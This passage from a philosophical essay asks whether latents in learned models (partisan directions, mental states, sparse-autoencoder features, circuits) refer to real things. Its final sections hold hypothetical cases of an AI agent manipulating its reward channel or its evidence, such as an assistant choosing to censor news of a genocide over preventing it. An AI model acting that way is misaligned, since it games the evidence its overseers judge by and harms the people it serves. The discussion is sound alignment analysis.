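Tam takes the gap to mean that the network contains more partisan information than its answers show. That may be right, but the probe was trained on many thousands of labelled tweets, while the model had to answer without any. It is also unclear how much the result depends on the network. Her analysis used the activity at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each tweet. In the earliest layers, that activity contains little information about the rest of the tweet, so the probe's poor performance in those layers doesn't show that simple word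 counts would fail. The latent therefore might not qualify as learned by the standard of Li and colleagues.

Her interventions are better evidence that the model uses the direction. She pushed the model's activity along it while the model completed 150 sentences on contested issues. With "Medicare for All would", a push to the left produced praise for a fairer system. A push to the right produced a warning of a "nightmare for taxpayers", attributed to a real Republican congressman, though Tam could not trace the words to him. Other results fit this pattern less well. Pushes to the left and to the right both produced arguments against repealing Obamacare. On adding judges to the Supreme Court, a push to the left produced an objection attributed to Barack Obama, and a push to the right produced a defence of the legality of adding them, which is roughly the reverse of the parties' positions.

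### The attribute, the talk or the stereotype

These directions could stand for a person's politics, for what people write about that person, or for a stereotype of people with those politics. We can't tell which from the labels. DW-NOMINATE scores are themselves latents, which political scientists infer from votes in Congress. A high correlation between the probes and the scores therefore means that two models' latents agree, although one model draws on votes and the other on text.

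People's scores sometimes differ from their reputations. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who is on the left of the Democratic Party, has a more moderate score than most people would expect, because she has sometimes joined Republicans in voting against bills that she thought did not go far enough. A latent that placed her on the far left would fit what most writers mean by "liberal" but not her score. Looking at many such cases would show whether the latent tracks scores or reputations.

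Tam's labels are institutional facts, since someone is a Republican member of Congress because people accept certain rules. Such a fact can change in a day, as when Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey moved from the Democrats to the Republicans around the start of 2020. If his tweets read much the same the week after as the week before, the latent would stay about the same, which would be an error if it stands for party membership but not if it stands for how partisans write. Tam acknowledges that her direction is whatever separates the two sets of tweets, and that it may not match other notions of partisanship. This is close to an operationalist reading. She also argues from the interventions that the direction is a genuine feature of the model's computation. The two claims are compatible, because a direction can be part of the network's computation whether or not it refers to partisanship in the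 world.

The model also shows some sign of stereotyping. Asked where in the United States to move, it suggested cities such as Portland and Seattle when pushed to the left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when pushed to the right. Its answers about cars and home energy were much the same either way. Associations like these can be accurate, so they count as stereotypes only if they are exaggerated. For example, if 60% of farmers in a region support a party, a model is stereotyping if it treats a writer as a supporter 90% of the time based only on the fact that the writer farms there.

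But even this wouldn't tell us what the latent refers to. It could be an inaccurate latent for people's politics or an accurate one for how writers portray them. Training gives a reason to prefer the latter. A language model learns to predict text, so if writers exaggerate, a latent that exaggerates in the same way will predict better than one that matches the survey figures. The two political directions therefore most plausibly refer to how people on each side write and how others write about them, which is also a social fact, though not the one the label describes. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) fits this interpretation. It compares seven models in 14 languages and reports that the language of the question systematically changes the models' apparent politics, with English drawing the most libertarian-left answers. The models may be reproducing what people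 write in each language, though developers' later training could also have affected some languages more than others.

The gap between an attribute and what people say about it is smaller for institutional facts than for facts about a ball. If nearly everyone in a country writes about a certain coin as money, pays with it and accepts it, then it is money. The gap is wide for depression, because most of a society can be mistaken about what depressed people are like.

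### World models with minds in them

Some researchers build social latents into the model instead of searching for them afterwards. Fei and Zhao (2026), in *Mental World Modeling*, divide the state of the world into two parts:

$$s_t = (s_t^{\text{phy}},\, s_t^{\text{ment}})$$

The physical part of the world model contains objects, bodies and surroundings. The mental part contains each person's beliefs, goals and emotions, together with social norms, roles and the general atmosphere. In one example, someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she is looking away. A model that tracks only the mug predicts that she will go to the cabinet. To predict her actions correctly, it needs a latent for where she thinks the mug is.

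False beliefs help us work out what a latent refers to. In most scenes, a mug is where a person thinks it is, so a latent could stand for either the mug's location or her belief about it. When the two differ, her behaviour follows the belief, and training on her behaviour can separate them. If she thinks the mug is on the table but it is in the cabinet, a latent for her belief should have the value "table", which correctly represents what she believes even though the belief is false.

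To test the idea, Fei and Zhao had existing language models fill in both parts of the state, work out what one person in the scene could observe, predict the result of each of six possible actions, and score those results. The 448 scenes were short stories in text, pictures or video. The measure of performance was F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and here resembles the percentage of correct choices. Averaged over eight models, direct answers scored 63.3 and the full procedure scored 87.9. People scored 98.5. The full procedure's score fell to 75.8 without the mental part, 71.4 without the physical part, and 81.5 when the two parts were predicted independently.

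The mental latents helped prediction, though the procedure without them did slightly better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which scored 74.6. In the model Fei and Zhao examined most closely, the whole procedure's gain over direct answers was largest for scenes about relations between people, at 26.4 points, against 14.0 for scenes about objects. They attribute this to the mental latents, but the comparison doesn't isolate the latents from the procedure's other steps, which may have contributed.

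It is less clear what the latents refer to. They are written descriptions under headings that the researchers chose, so they inherit their meaning from English, much as a chatbot's words might. The people in the stories were invented for the test, and their beliefs are whatever the authors and annotators decided. Fei and Zhao describe the mental state as a modelling abstraction that holds whatever is needed for prediction and doesn't reproduce anyone's conscious experience, which suits an instrumental reading. But they also call mental states causes of behaviour rather than explanations added afterwards, which suits a realist reading.

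The mental part also mixes several kinds of latent. A belief may cause someone to act, while a tense atmosphere is more plausibly a composite of how everyone in the room feels and behaves. The rules of basketball, another example, are institutional. It would therefore be a mistake to give a single verdict on whether the mental state is real.

### Are only physical facts real?

A physicalist who holds that only particles and forces exist will say that none of these latents refers to anything. Fei and Zhao prove that a purely physical description can fail to predict what people do, because two scenes can match physically and differ in what people believe. Their physical description includes furniture and facial expressions but not brains, so the physicalist can reply that if two scenes matched in every particle, the beliefs would match too.

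Most physicalists don't need to deny that money exists. They can say that physical facts, including facts about people's brains and behaviour, fix all the facts about money, even though no short physical description covers coins, paper and entries in a bank's computer. Claiming that money isn't real at all would leave sociology and economics without a subject. For example, it would be hard to say what economists discovered when they found that very rapid growth in the money supply tends to raise prices.

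Money differs from the spirits that some people use to explain storms, though an opponent could accept this consequence and compare the two, since people's beliefs seem to account for both. A note counts as money because people treat it in certain ways, and the claim that it is money means little more than that. The claim that a spirit caused a storm is false even if people believe in the spirit, because it means more than that they believe in it.

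A model of money can be right or wrong even though money, unlike rocks, did not exist before people had some idea of it. A milder objection is that such a model has nothing prior to match. But the pieces of a smashed rock did not exist before someone smashed it either, and a model can still be right or wrong about their shapes. Observers from another planet could study our banks without influencing them and make good or bad predictions about prices. The difference between money and rocks does matter to people who make the rules. A parliament drafting a law to allow a new kind of marriage has not made a mistake just because no such marriages exist yet. Once the law is in force, sociologists can study those marriages like anything else.

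To judge whether a social latent refers to something real, it is therefore better to ask whether the fact depends on the model than whether it depends on people. The Indian banknotes would have lost their status in 2016 even if nobody had trained a network on them. The bank's 10% default rate fails this test because it resulted from using the model. If every lender in a country treated the model's rating as final, "creditworthy" would become an institutional status that the rating confers. The model could then hardly be wrong about who had that status, though it could still be wrong about who would repay.

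## Should ontological parsimony govern the reading?

Someone interpreting a model could assume as little as possible, and so avoid deciding whether depression or creditworthiness exists. This rule is Ockham's razor, usually stated as a ban on multiplying entities beyond necessity. Machine learning researchers also appeal to the razor, but they often mean a different kind of simplicity, and a model can be simple in one sense but not another.

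### Three rules with one name

For a learner choosing between models, the razor usually means a preference for short descriptions. Jorma Rissanen made this precise by treating a model as a way of encoding data. As *Predictive Information* explains, an efficient code has two costs: the bits that describe how the data deviate from the model's predictions, and the bits that specify the model's parameters. The learner minimises the total,

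$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

where $M$ is the model and $D$ the data. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) adds that different contexts may call for different weights on simplicity. The razor can also mean a preference for few latents. Or it can be a rule for interpreting a finished model, which tells the reader to assume few kinds of entity. Only this last rule is ontological parsimony.

Suppose 1,000 people take ten tests and we standardise the scores. If every pair of tests has its own correlation, we need $10 \times 9 / 2 = 45$ numbers. If a single common factor, such as general intelligence, explains the correlations, we need only ten loadings, because the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. In Rissanen's scheme each parameter takes roughly $\tfrac12 \log_2 1000 \approx 5$ bits, so the correlations take about 224 bits and the loadings about 50. A preference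 for short descriptions therefore favours the factor, unless the free correlations save more than about 174 bits in describing the scores. A preference for few latents favours the free correlations, which use none. Ontological parsimony also favours the free correlations if we would take the factor to be a real thing called intelligence.

A model with few latents can also have a long description. The ball's position and speed fit into one number if we alternate their digits, so that a position of 0.38 and a speed of 0.82 become 0.3882. At the same speed, a position of 0.39 becomes 0.3892 and a position of 0.40 becomes 0.4802. Equal steps on the screen become very unequal steps in the latent, and the decoder has to be more complex to undo this.

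### An argument for silence

The case for applying ontological parsimony to learned models can be put as an argument:

1. We should take a model to be committed only to what its success requires.
2. Its success requires only that it gets the distribution of the observables right.
3. So its latents need no referents.

Much of what we have seen supports the second premise. The formula for $p(x)$ integrates the latents out, and random draws from a model's own posterior fit its description as well as the ball does. The conclusion is also modest, because the argument supports at most what the philosopher Elliott Sober calls the razor of silence, under which we don't assert that something exists. He distinguishes this from the razor of denial, under which we assert that it doesn't exist.

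In the best-known account of ontological commitment, W. V. O. Quine's "On What There Is" (1948), a theory is committed to whatever its variables must range over for the theory to be true. For example, "There are prime numbers above a million" is committed to numbers. The Ramsey sentence for the ball model begins "there are two quantities such that", so anyone who asserts it is committed to two quantities. Someone who asserts only that the formula gives the right probabilities is committed to less, because the $z$ in the integral ranges over pairs of numbers, not over anything physical. Quine's criterion identifies what a theory implies exists, but the theory may be wrong.

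It also lets people escape a commitment by restating the theory without the variable. The logician William Craig proved in 1953 that, under mild conditions, one can remove the theoretical terms from a theory and keep all its observational consequences. But the restated theory generally has infinitely many axioms, so it loses the brevity of the original. Quine cared about the simplicity of our theories as a whole, so he would probably have kept the entities. In 1951 he compared physical objects to Homer's gods because we posit both to organise experience, but he thought physical objects were the better posit because they organise it more efficiently.

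Van Fraassen's empiricism, which requires only that a theory be right about everything observable, is closer to the argument. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he counts as observable whatever people could perceive without instruments under suitable conditions. Jupiter's moons qualify because an astronaut could see them from nearby, but electrons do not. By this standard the ball is observable even though its position is latent for the ball model. Van Fraassen's view is therefore a reason to be agnostic about force, and perhaps about intelligence, but not about the ball. People have other ways of finding out about balls, so the limits of a camera are a poor guide to what they should believe, even if one insists that the model's only observables are pixels.

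### When simplicity is evidence

Sober argues that simplicity is sometimes evidence, though for different reasons in different cases. A comparison from Ismael, in *Simplicity as a Guide to Scientific Metaphysics*, illustrates one of them. Scientists are like people fishing in a murky pond, who can't see how many fish are on their lines. If two lines always move together, it is natural to suspect a single fish. Suppose a fish pulls in one of four directions at random. Two independent fish would agree on ten pulls in a row with a probability of $1/4^{10}$, about one in a million, whereas a single fish would agree with itself every time. The hypothesis with fewer fish is better because it makes the observations more probable. (The lines could also be tangled, so the evidence isn't conclusive.)

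This reason no longer applies if the hypotheses give the same probability to everything we could observe. The data can't be evidence against an extra fish that never pulls on anything. We can decline to assert that it exists, but we can't infer from the pulls that it doesn't.

Sober and Malcolm Forster discussed another reason in 1994, based on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. A model with many adjustable parameters fits the noise in its data as well as the pattern. Akaike showed that, under certain conditions, a good estimate of how well a fitted model will predict new data of the same kind is

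$$\log L_{\max} - k$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the highest probability that the model can give to the present data and $k$ is its number of adjustable parameters. For the ten tests, the common factor should predict better unless the free correlations raise $\log L_{\max}$ by more than 35, which is about 50 bits. Rissanen's rule required 174 bits, so the two rules disagree whenever the improvement lies between these figures.

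Akaike's result supports a claim about predictions. A common factor could be false and still be the best predictor when the sample is 1,000 people, and with a million people the free correlations might predict better. Neither rule could be used to distinguish depression as a common cause from a network of symptoms that matches it exactly, since both models have the same number of parameters.

### Counting independent ways to vary

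Ismael gives simplicity a larger role. She proposes that choosing a physical ontology means choosing the ultimate degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which nature can vary. Her example is a desktop sculpture with seven balls on moving rods. If it stood in a dark room with a light on each ball, a scientist would see only seven moving points. Describing their positions would take 21 numbers, three for each ball. But the sculpture has only four moving parts, and each moves along a fixed path. Most combinations of the 21 numbers therefore never occur, however the scientist pushes the balls, and four numbers are enough to give the position of every ball.

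According to Ismael, the scientist can settle on four moving parts without believing that nature is simple, because each further part would add a freedom of movement for which there is no evidence. This resembles the razor of silence but leads to a different reading of the model. The scientist stays silent about a fifth part and concludes that the sculpture has four.

The number four also depends on what the scientist does to the sculpture. Pulling harder detaches the rods, and enough heat melts the balls. Every fixed connection holds only for a certain range of interventions, and a wider range reveals new degrees of freedom. Similarly, a latent for the ball's position treats the ball as one thing, which no longer works if someone cuts the ball in half.

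Ismael considers the objection that one could use the alternating-digits trick to rearrange the states of any system along a line and claim that it has a single degree of freedom. She answers that the rearrangement doesn't preserve the distances between states, which reflect how the system moves. She also accepts that counting degrees of freedom doesn't determine how to divide them among parts. The count therefore gives no reason to prefer position and speed to their sum and difference.

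Another objection is that anyone who wants to stay close to the evidence should only describe the phenomena. Ismael replies that caution is secondary to predicting what will happen in cases nobody has tried, which scientists do by modelling what lies behind the phenomena. If she is right, the second premise of the argument for silence needs re-examining, because success may require modelling more than the distribution of what we have observed.

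### When someone moves the lamp

Suppose a ball rolls between walls at 0 and 100 cm, and a lamp casts the ball's shadow 10 cm to the right of the ball. One model has a latent for the ball's position and a rule that puts the shadow 10 cm to the right. Another has a latent for the shadow's position, which varies between 10 and 110 cm, and a rule that puts the ball 10 cm to the left. Both models assign the same probability to every clip.

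Now somebody moves the lamp so that the shadow falls 20 cm from the ball. Changing 10 to 20 in the model that starts from the ball makes its predictions right again. The same change in the model that starts from the shadow leaves the shadow where it was and puts the ball between −10 and 90 cm, partly inside the wall, so we also have to shift the shadow's range. Although both models predicted the old clips equally well, the model that starts from the shadow needs two corrections instead of one.

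A defender of the second premise can reply that clips with the lamp in its new place are observations too, so success still requires only getting the distribution of observables right under every condition. This is true, but the number of conditions grows quickly. Ten features of the scene with two settings each give 1,024 combinations. A model with a separate rule for each feature might learn ten rules from a few combinations and predict the rest, provided the features act separately. A model that only stores distributions would need data on all 1,024.

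Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it performs well enough under a sufficiently wide range of changes to that environment. The theorem takes the variables as given, so it doesn't determine which latents an agent should have, but it suggests that robust success requires more than matching one distribution.

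A model that predicts correctly in all 1,024 combinations could in principle be right by luck. The second premise is therefore true if "requires" means logical necessity. But then the argument proves too much, because our own success in dealing with balls would, in the same sense, require only the right sequence of sense impressions. If "requires" means what a learner with limited data needs, the premise is doubtful.

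Van Fraassen answers the demand for an explanation by arguing that successful theories are no miracle, because scientists discard the unsuccessful ones, much as natural selection leaves only mice that run from cats. This explains why the models we keep have predicted well so far, but not why one of them should be right about a lamp position that nobody has tried. Taking no position on what a latent refers to is therefore easiest to defend when the evidence comes from a single set of conditions, and harder if the latent still supports accurate predictions after the conditions change.

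### Patterns that shorten the description

In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett uses brevity to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. He presents pictures of 900 black or white dots that contain the same simple arrangement of blocks with different amounts of noise. Recording a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Alternatively, one can describe the blocks in a few bits and then record which dots depart from them. If 1% of the dots are wrong, an efficient code for the exceptions takes about 73 bits, and if 25% are wrong, it takes about 730. At 50%, this method saves nothing, and the pattern is gone. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing them bit by bit, whether or not anyone has found that description.

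The ball easily passes this test. One of the clips that Fraccaro and colleagues used has 20,480 black-or-white pixels in all, so listing them takes 20,480 bits. The ball's starting position and velocity are four numbers, which take 64 bits at 16 bits each. Together with the rules for bouncing and drawing, these numbers should reproduce nearly all of the clip.

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross turn this into a general account of existence, on which to exist is to be a real pattern. They also require that the pattern support predictions about cases beyond the data and that it not be redundant. Lewis's object made of coffee, a sparrow and a left shoe fails because tracking the three separately predicts just as much. Temperature and money can pass because each allows predictions at its own scale that nobody could make in practice from the particles. On this account,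 preferring short descriptions adds entities to the ontology instead of removing them.

Dennett and the defender of silence agree that latents shorten the description of the pixels. Dennett thinks that is nearly all there is to being real. He accepts that two people may find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other with fewer exceptions, and that there may be no further fact about which is right. On his view, the sum and difference of position and speed would be as real as position and speed, and so would the squirgle's scratch.

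This seems acceptable as an account of patterns, but it doesn't settle what a latent refers to, because a cartoon with identical pixels would compress equally well.

### Two states or infinitely many

Compression is an unreliable guide because a process may not have a single smallest model. The smallest model for producing a sequence can differ from the smallest model for predicting it. The standard example is the "simple nonunifilar source", which has two hidden states, A and B. In A it always emits a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In B it either emits a 1 and stays or emits a 0 and returns to A, again with equal probability. The output consists of runs of 1s separated by single 0s.

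To produce such a sequence, one needs a coin and a record of the current state. An observer who wants to predict it has a harder task. A 0 shows that the source has just returned to A, but a 1 emitted in A leaves the next state uncertain. After $n$ ones in a row since the last 0, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(B) = \frac{n}{n+1}, \qquad P(\text{next symbol is } 0) = \frac{n}{2(n+1)}$$

The chance of a 0 is therefore 0, then 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, approaching one half without reaching it. Every value of $n$ gives a different prediction, so a perfect predictor needs infinitely many states.

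*Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* (2011) calls a model unifilar if its current state and the next symbol always determine its next state. The smallest unifilar predictor of a process is its ε-machine. For this source, as *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) points out, any unifilar model has infinitely many states. On average, it takes 1 bit to record the state of the two-state source and about 2.71 bits to record the state of its ε-machine, a figure that *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) gives. (The second number is finite because long runs are rare.)

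A reader who counted the hidden states in the best predictive model could therefore be badly misled. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* fits unifilar models with one to five states to data from this source, and predicts that the estimated memory will grow with the amount of data. The reader would keep finding more hidden structure, although the source has only two states.

The rule about few latents gives yet another answer, a single precise latent, because the observer's belief is one number between 0 and 1. A rough predictor can also work with six states. It counts consecutive ones up to four and predicts a 0 with probability 0.45 after any longer run, and that probability is never off by more than 0.05.

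Jurgens and Crutchfield note in *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2021) that optimal prediction of simply defined processes often requires uncountably many features. According to *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020), one of these processes is Mess3, the three-state process behind the fractal that transformers learned to represent.

Which generator is smallest depends on how one measures size. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* (2017) notes that the generator with the fewest states can differ from the one whose states take the fewest bits to record. *The Ambiguity of Simplicity* (2016) compares classical and quantum descriptions of processes and finds that which of two processes is simpler can depend on the kind of description used.

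Parsimony picks out one model once we fix the purpose and the class of models. Two finite ε-machines that generate the same process are identical except for the names of their states, and *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries* (2026) builds on this fact. But it does not claim that the ε-machine is the smallest of all hidden models, including nonunifilar ones. The uniqueness comes from considering only unifilar models, which is sensible for prediction but is not evidence about how the source works.

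### Units inside a network

People who interpret trained networks rely on parsimony every day. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for better units with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second model, with declared latents, whose observables are the first network's activity $x$. Its encoder turns $x$ into a long list of latents $f(x)$, most of them zero for any given input, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ as a sum of directions, one for each active latent. Training minimises

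$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

where $S$ penalises codes with many active latents. The hope was that a large enough autoencoder would find the network's true units.

The sparsity penalty favours having few latents active at a time, which can mean more latents in total. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, and a blue square activates two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination, each input activates only one, so the penalty is lower. This example comes from Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), who asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether the latents form a unique and complete list of units that cannot be broken down further.

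"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" studies eight new autoencoders trained on the language model GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two existing ones for Gemma 2 2B. It compares sizes by adding latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller autoencoder had missed, while one that worsened it duplicated something already there. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", with no counterpart in the one with 768. The larger one had 657 latents with no close match in the smaller one, so the smaller one was incomplete.

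The larger lists had a different defect, which was that some of their entries could be broken down into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the autoencoder with 49,152 latents, to see whether these directions were sums of simpler ones. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original latent out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of smaller autoencoders.

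They conclude that no single size gives the true units and researchers should choose the size that suits their task. The evidence that the lists are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that the latents are compound. The breakdown accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of "Einstein" may not be a sum of these parts. The study also covers only two models and no very large autoencoders.

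Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, had already proposed to replace sparsity with description length. If $L_0$ latents are active out of $D$, and each active value takes $B$ bits, the code for one word or word fragment takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. A typical autoencoder for GPT-2 has 65 active latents out of 25,000. With 7 bits per value, this gives 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for sending the network's 768 activations directly. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens needs only one active latent. Ayonrinde and colleagues put its cost at 13,993 bits, but their own formula gives about 2,006. That is still more than 1,405, though the margin is much smaller, and the 1,405 bits buy only an approximate copy. (These figures leave out the cost of the dictionary, which would be astronomical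 in the last case.)

Their rule also limits how far latents can be split. Suppose 10% of inputs contain something blue and 10% something square, independently. Adding a separate latent for "blue and square" lowers the average number of active latents from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the description length from 0.94 to 0.95 bits. If instead 8% of inputs contain both, the separate latent lowers the description length to 0.69 bits and is worth having. On images of handwritten digits, the shortest descriptions used latents for pen strokes, while sparser codes used latents for nearly whole digits and denser codes used latents for small fragments.

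Description length seems a better rule than sparsity alone because it favors strokes as the units for digits, and strokes look like the right units. But under this rule, whether "blue square" is a unit depends on how often blue things are square in the sample, so the same network could have different units for different collections of text. Ayonrinde and colleagues do not guarantee that the latents they find are the factors that generated the data.

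### Many explanations of one network

Other researchers try to explain how a network computes something by finding a circuit, a part of the network that performs the computation by itself. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether such explanations are unique. They used networks small enough to test exhaustively, such as one with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

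In this network they found 85 circuits that each gave every answer correctly. They then tried to interpret every neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for parts that responded to interventions as the algorithms' steps would. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

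As hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though only up to about four tasks. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Simplicity may not be a good enough reason to choose one explanation over another. For example, "exclusive or" can be written as "$a$ or $b$, and not both" or as "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". With AND, OR and NOT gates, the first needs one NOT and the second needs two, but it would be rash to conclude from this that a network uses the first. Méloux and colleagues similarly doubt that one extra node is a reason to reject an entirely different explanation, and report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments.

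They found several circuits that each do the whole job, but these may simply be spares. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) recounts that researchers have found parts of language models that take over when someone disables the usual ones. In such cases, several circuits can be the correct answer, and a rule that kept only the smallest would miss working parts. Their finding of several incompatible interpretations of the same neurons is a more serious problem, because spares can't explain it.

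*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tests pretrained language models from three families and also finds that more than one group of neurons can be sufficient for a behaviour, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to tiny networks. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven reasonable choices an analyst must make and reports that evidence about circuits is not robust to these changes. So before asking what a discovered latent refers to, we may have to accept that the network's activity supports several lists of latents, and that the preferred list partly reflects the analyst's choices.

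### Preferences and mistakes

Parsimony does particularly badly at separating what people want from how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two latents: a reward function $R$, for what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour. An observer who knows the person's complete behaviour, $\pi$, still knows only that

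$$p(R) = \pi$$

The moves of a chess player who usually loses fit several combinations of two latents, what the player wants and how they plan. The natural reading is that the player wants to win and plays imperfectly. The same moves also fit a player who wants nothing and simply makes them, a perfectly rational player who wants to make exactly these moves, and a perfectly irrational player who wants to avoid them. They even fit the natural reading with both latents reversed, where the player wants to lose and plans against their own wishes in the same imperfect way.

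Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any pair of planner and reward determines the behaviour by a short calculation, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The three degenerate readings are almost as simple as the behaviour, because a short program can construct each of them from it. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a short program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what people want from its opposite. More observations don't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows everything the person would do.

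They only conjecture that the natural reading is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must contain much detail about human error, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also concede that program length depends on the programming language, and that their result fails in a language contrived to make the natural reading short. But the reversed reading is troubling even without the conjecture.

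The most ontologically parsimonious reading, the one that assumes the fewest entities, is that the chess player wants nothing, but hardly anyone would accept it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about each other's wants must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they could not have learned from behaviour alone. An observer could get further evidence by looking inside the player's head, but someone would have to interpret that evidence too, and even a network with six hidden neurons had thousands of interpretations.

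## Goals stated in terms of latents

People who only want predictions can often ignore what a latent refers to, but an agent with a goal can't. Suppose someone tells a robot to keep the ball in the middle of the table. The robot receives only pixels, so it infers the ball's position and acts to bring that latent to the target value. Now someone tapes a photograph of a centred ball over the lens. If the latent refers to the ball, the robot has wrongly inferred that it succeeded, but if the latent refers to the image, the robot has succeeded without moving the ball.

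Designers could avoid this problem by stating goals in terms of observations. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an ideal agent, maximises the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. But de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the reward is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. He would rather put the goal itself into the agent, in terms of the things its model describes.

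### What people want

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that human values also depend on latents. People care about other people, trees and cars, and they infer all of these from light and sound. He models a person as an agent with a world model $M$ and a utility function $u$, who picks the action $a$ with the highest

$$\mathbb{E}_M\big[u(Z) \mid x, a\big]$$

where $x$ is what the person has observed and $Z$ stands for the latents. The person can calculate only this expectation, but $u$ applies to the latents' true values. For example, someone might pay to have their name engraved on a plaque on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. They want the name to be there, even though they would never find out if the engraver left it off.

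People don't have to work out most of $Z$ to choose between options. If $u$ is a sum with one term for each person's happiness, and a choice affects only one person, the other terms are the same for every option and cancel out. People can therefore value the happiness of strangers they have never thought about. But an assistant can't learn how much someone values those strangers by watching that person's choices, because none of the choices affects the strangers.

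Wentworth's "pointers problem" is the problem of specifying which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latents in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Without some answer, an assistant has no definite target.

### Ranking pictures of worlds

An assistant could try to learn someone's values by asking them to rank possible worlds from pictures. In Wentworth's example, one of the worlds contains a genocide in a country that gets little attention. The person would much prefer a world without the genocide, but if the pictures don't show it, they will rank the two worlds about equally. If some pictures do show mass graves, they probably come from news broadcasts, so the assistant may conclude that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news.

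For example, suppose the person takes 100 points off a world if they notice a genocide and nothing if they don't. The pictures reveal a genocide 90% of the time with a free press and 5% of the time with a censored one. The average score is then −90 for a genocide with a free press, −5 for a genocide with a censored press and 0 for no genocide. When the press is free, an assistant that predicts these scores accurately will value preventing a genocide at 90 points and censoring the news of it at 85, whereas the person values prevention at 100 points and censorship at 0. If prevention's drawbacks are over 5 points worse than censorship's, the assistant will choose censorship.

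The person gave honest scores and the assistant predicted them correctly. But the scores measured the person's estimate of $u(Z)$, and one can raise that estimate either by changing $Z$ or by changing the evidence about $Z$.

Asking the person to rank the assistant's actions directly, without the pictures, would help only if the person could predict their effects. Many effects would be too complicated to work out, and some actions might not fit into the person's model at all. Wentworth suggests, for example, that premodern thinkers could not have evaluated genetic engineering.

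### Ghosts and friction

This diagnosis assumes that the latent has a true value that the estimate can get wrong. Wentworth's counterexample is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, and would not be satisfied merely by believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world could make the latent's value right or wrong.

An assistant would still have to act. It could ignore this part of the person's values, fake signs of contented ghosts (which would again serve the estimate), or look for something real that is close to what the person has in mind, such as respecting the wishes of the dead. Lewis's rule is that a term names whatever nearly fits the theory that introduced it. This would support the last option if those wishes are close enough to being ghosts, which people could reasonably dispute.

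Wentworth doesn't think all latents are like this. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even a learner with a very different model could discover that examining one tree gives information about others. (His later work with Lorell on natural latents is an attempt to make this idea precise.)

Goals stated in terms of ordinary latents can also cause trouble. Steinhardt worried that an AI with a misspecified model would infer the wrong values. Wentworth considers the problem more severe, because the faulty model may be the human's own, which designers can't choose. Suppose someone who has never heard of friction asks a robot to roll a ball at 10 cm per second for two seconds. Friction slows the ball by 2 cm per second every second. The robot could start the ball at 10, start it at 12 so that its average speed is 10, or keep pushing it to hold it at 10. The person's model doesn't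 distinguish between these options. The robot will mispredict where the ball goes if it adopts that model, but its own more accurate model has no single quantity that matches what the person means by "the speed".

The robot could explain friction and ask again. This seems right for balls, and it fits an objection in a review posted with *The Pointers Problem*, that people keep learning and don't have one fixed model. The reviewer suggests stating a person's utility in a loose basic model, and requiring every more detailed hypothesis the person might adopt to include a map back to it. The utility would then apply no matter which hypothesis turned out to be true. But this assumes the basic model can accommodate whatever the person might discover, and someone still has to supply the maps.

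### Carrying a goal into a new model

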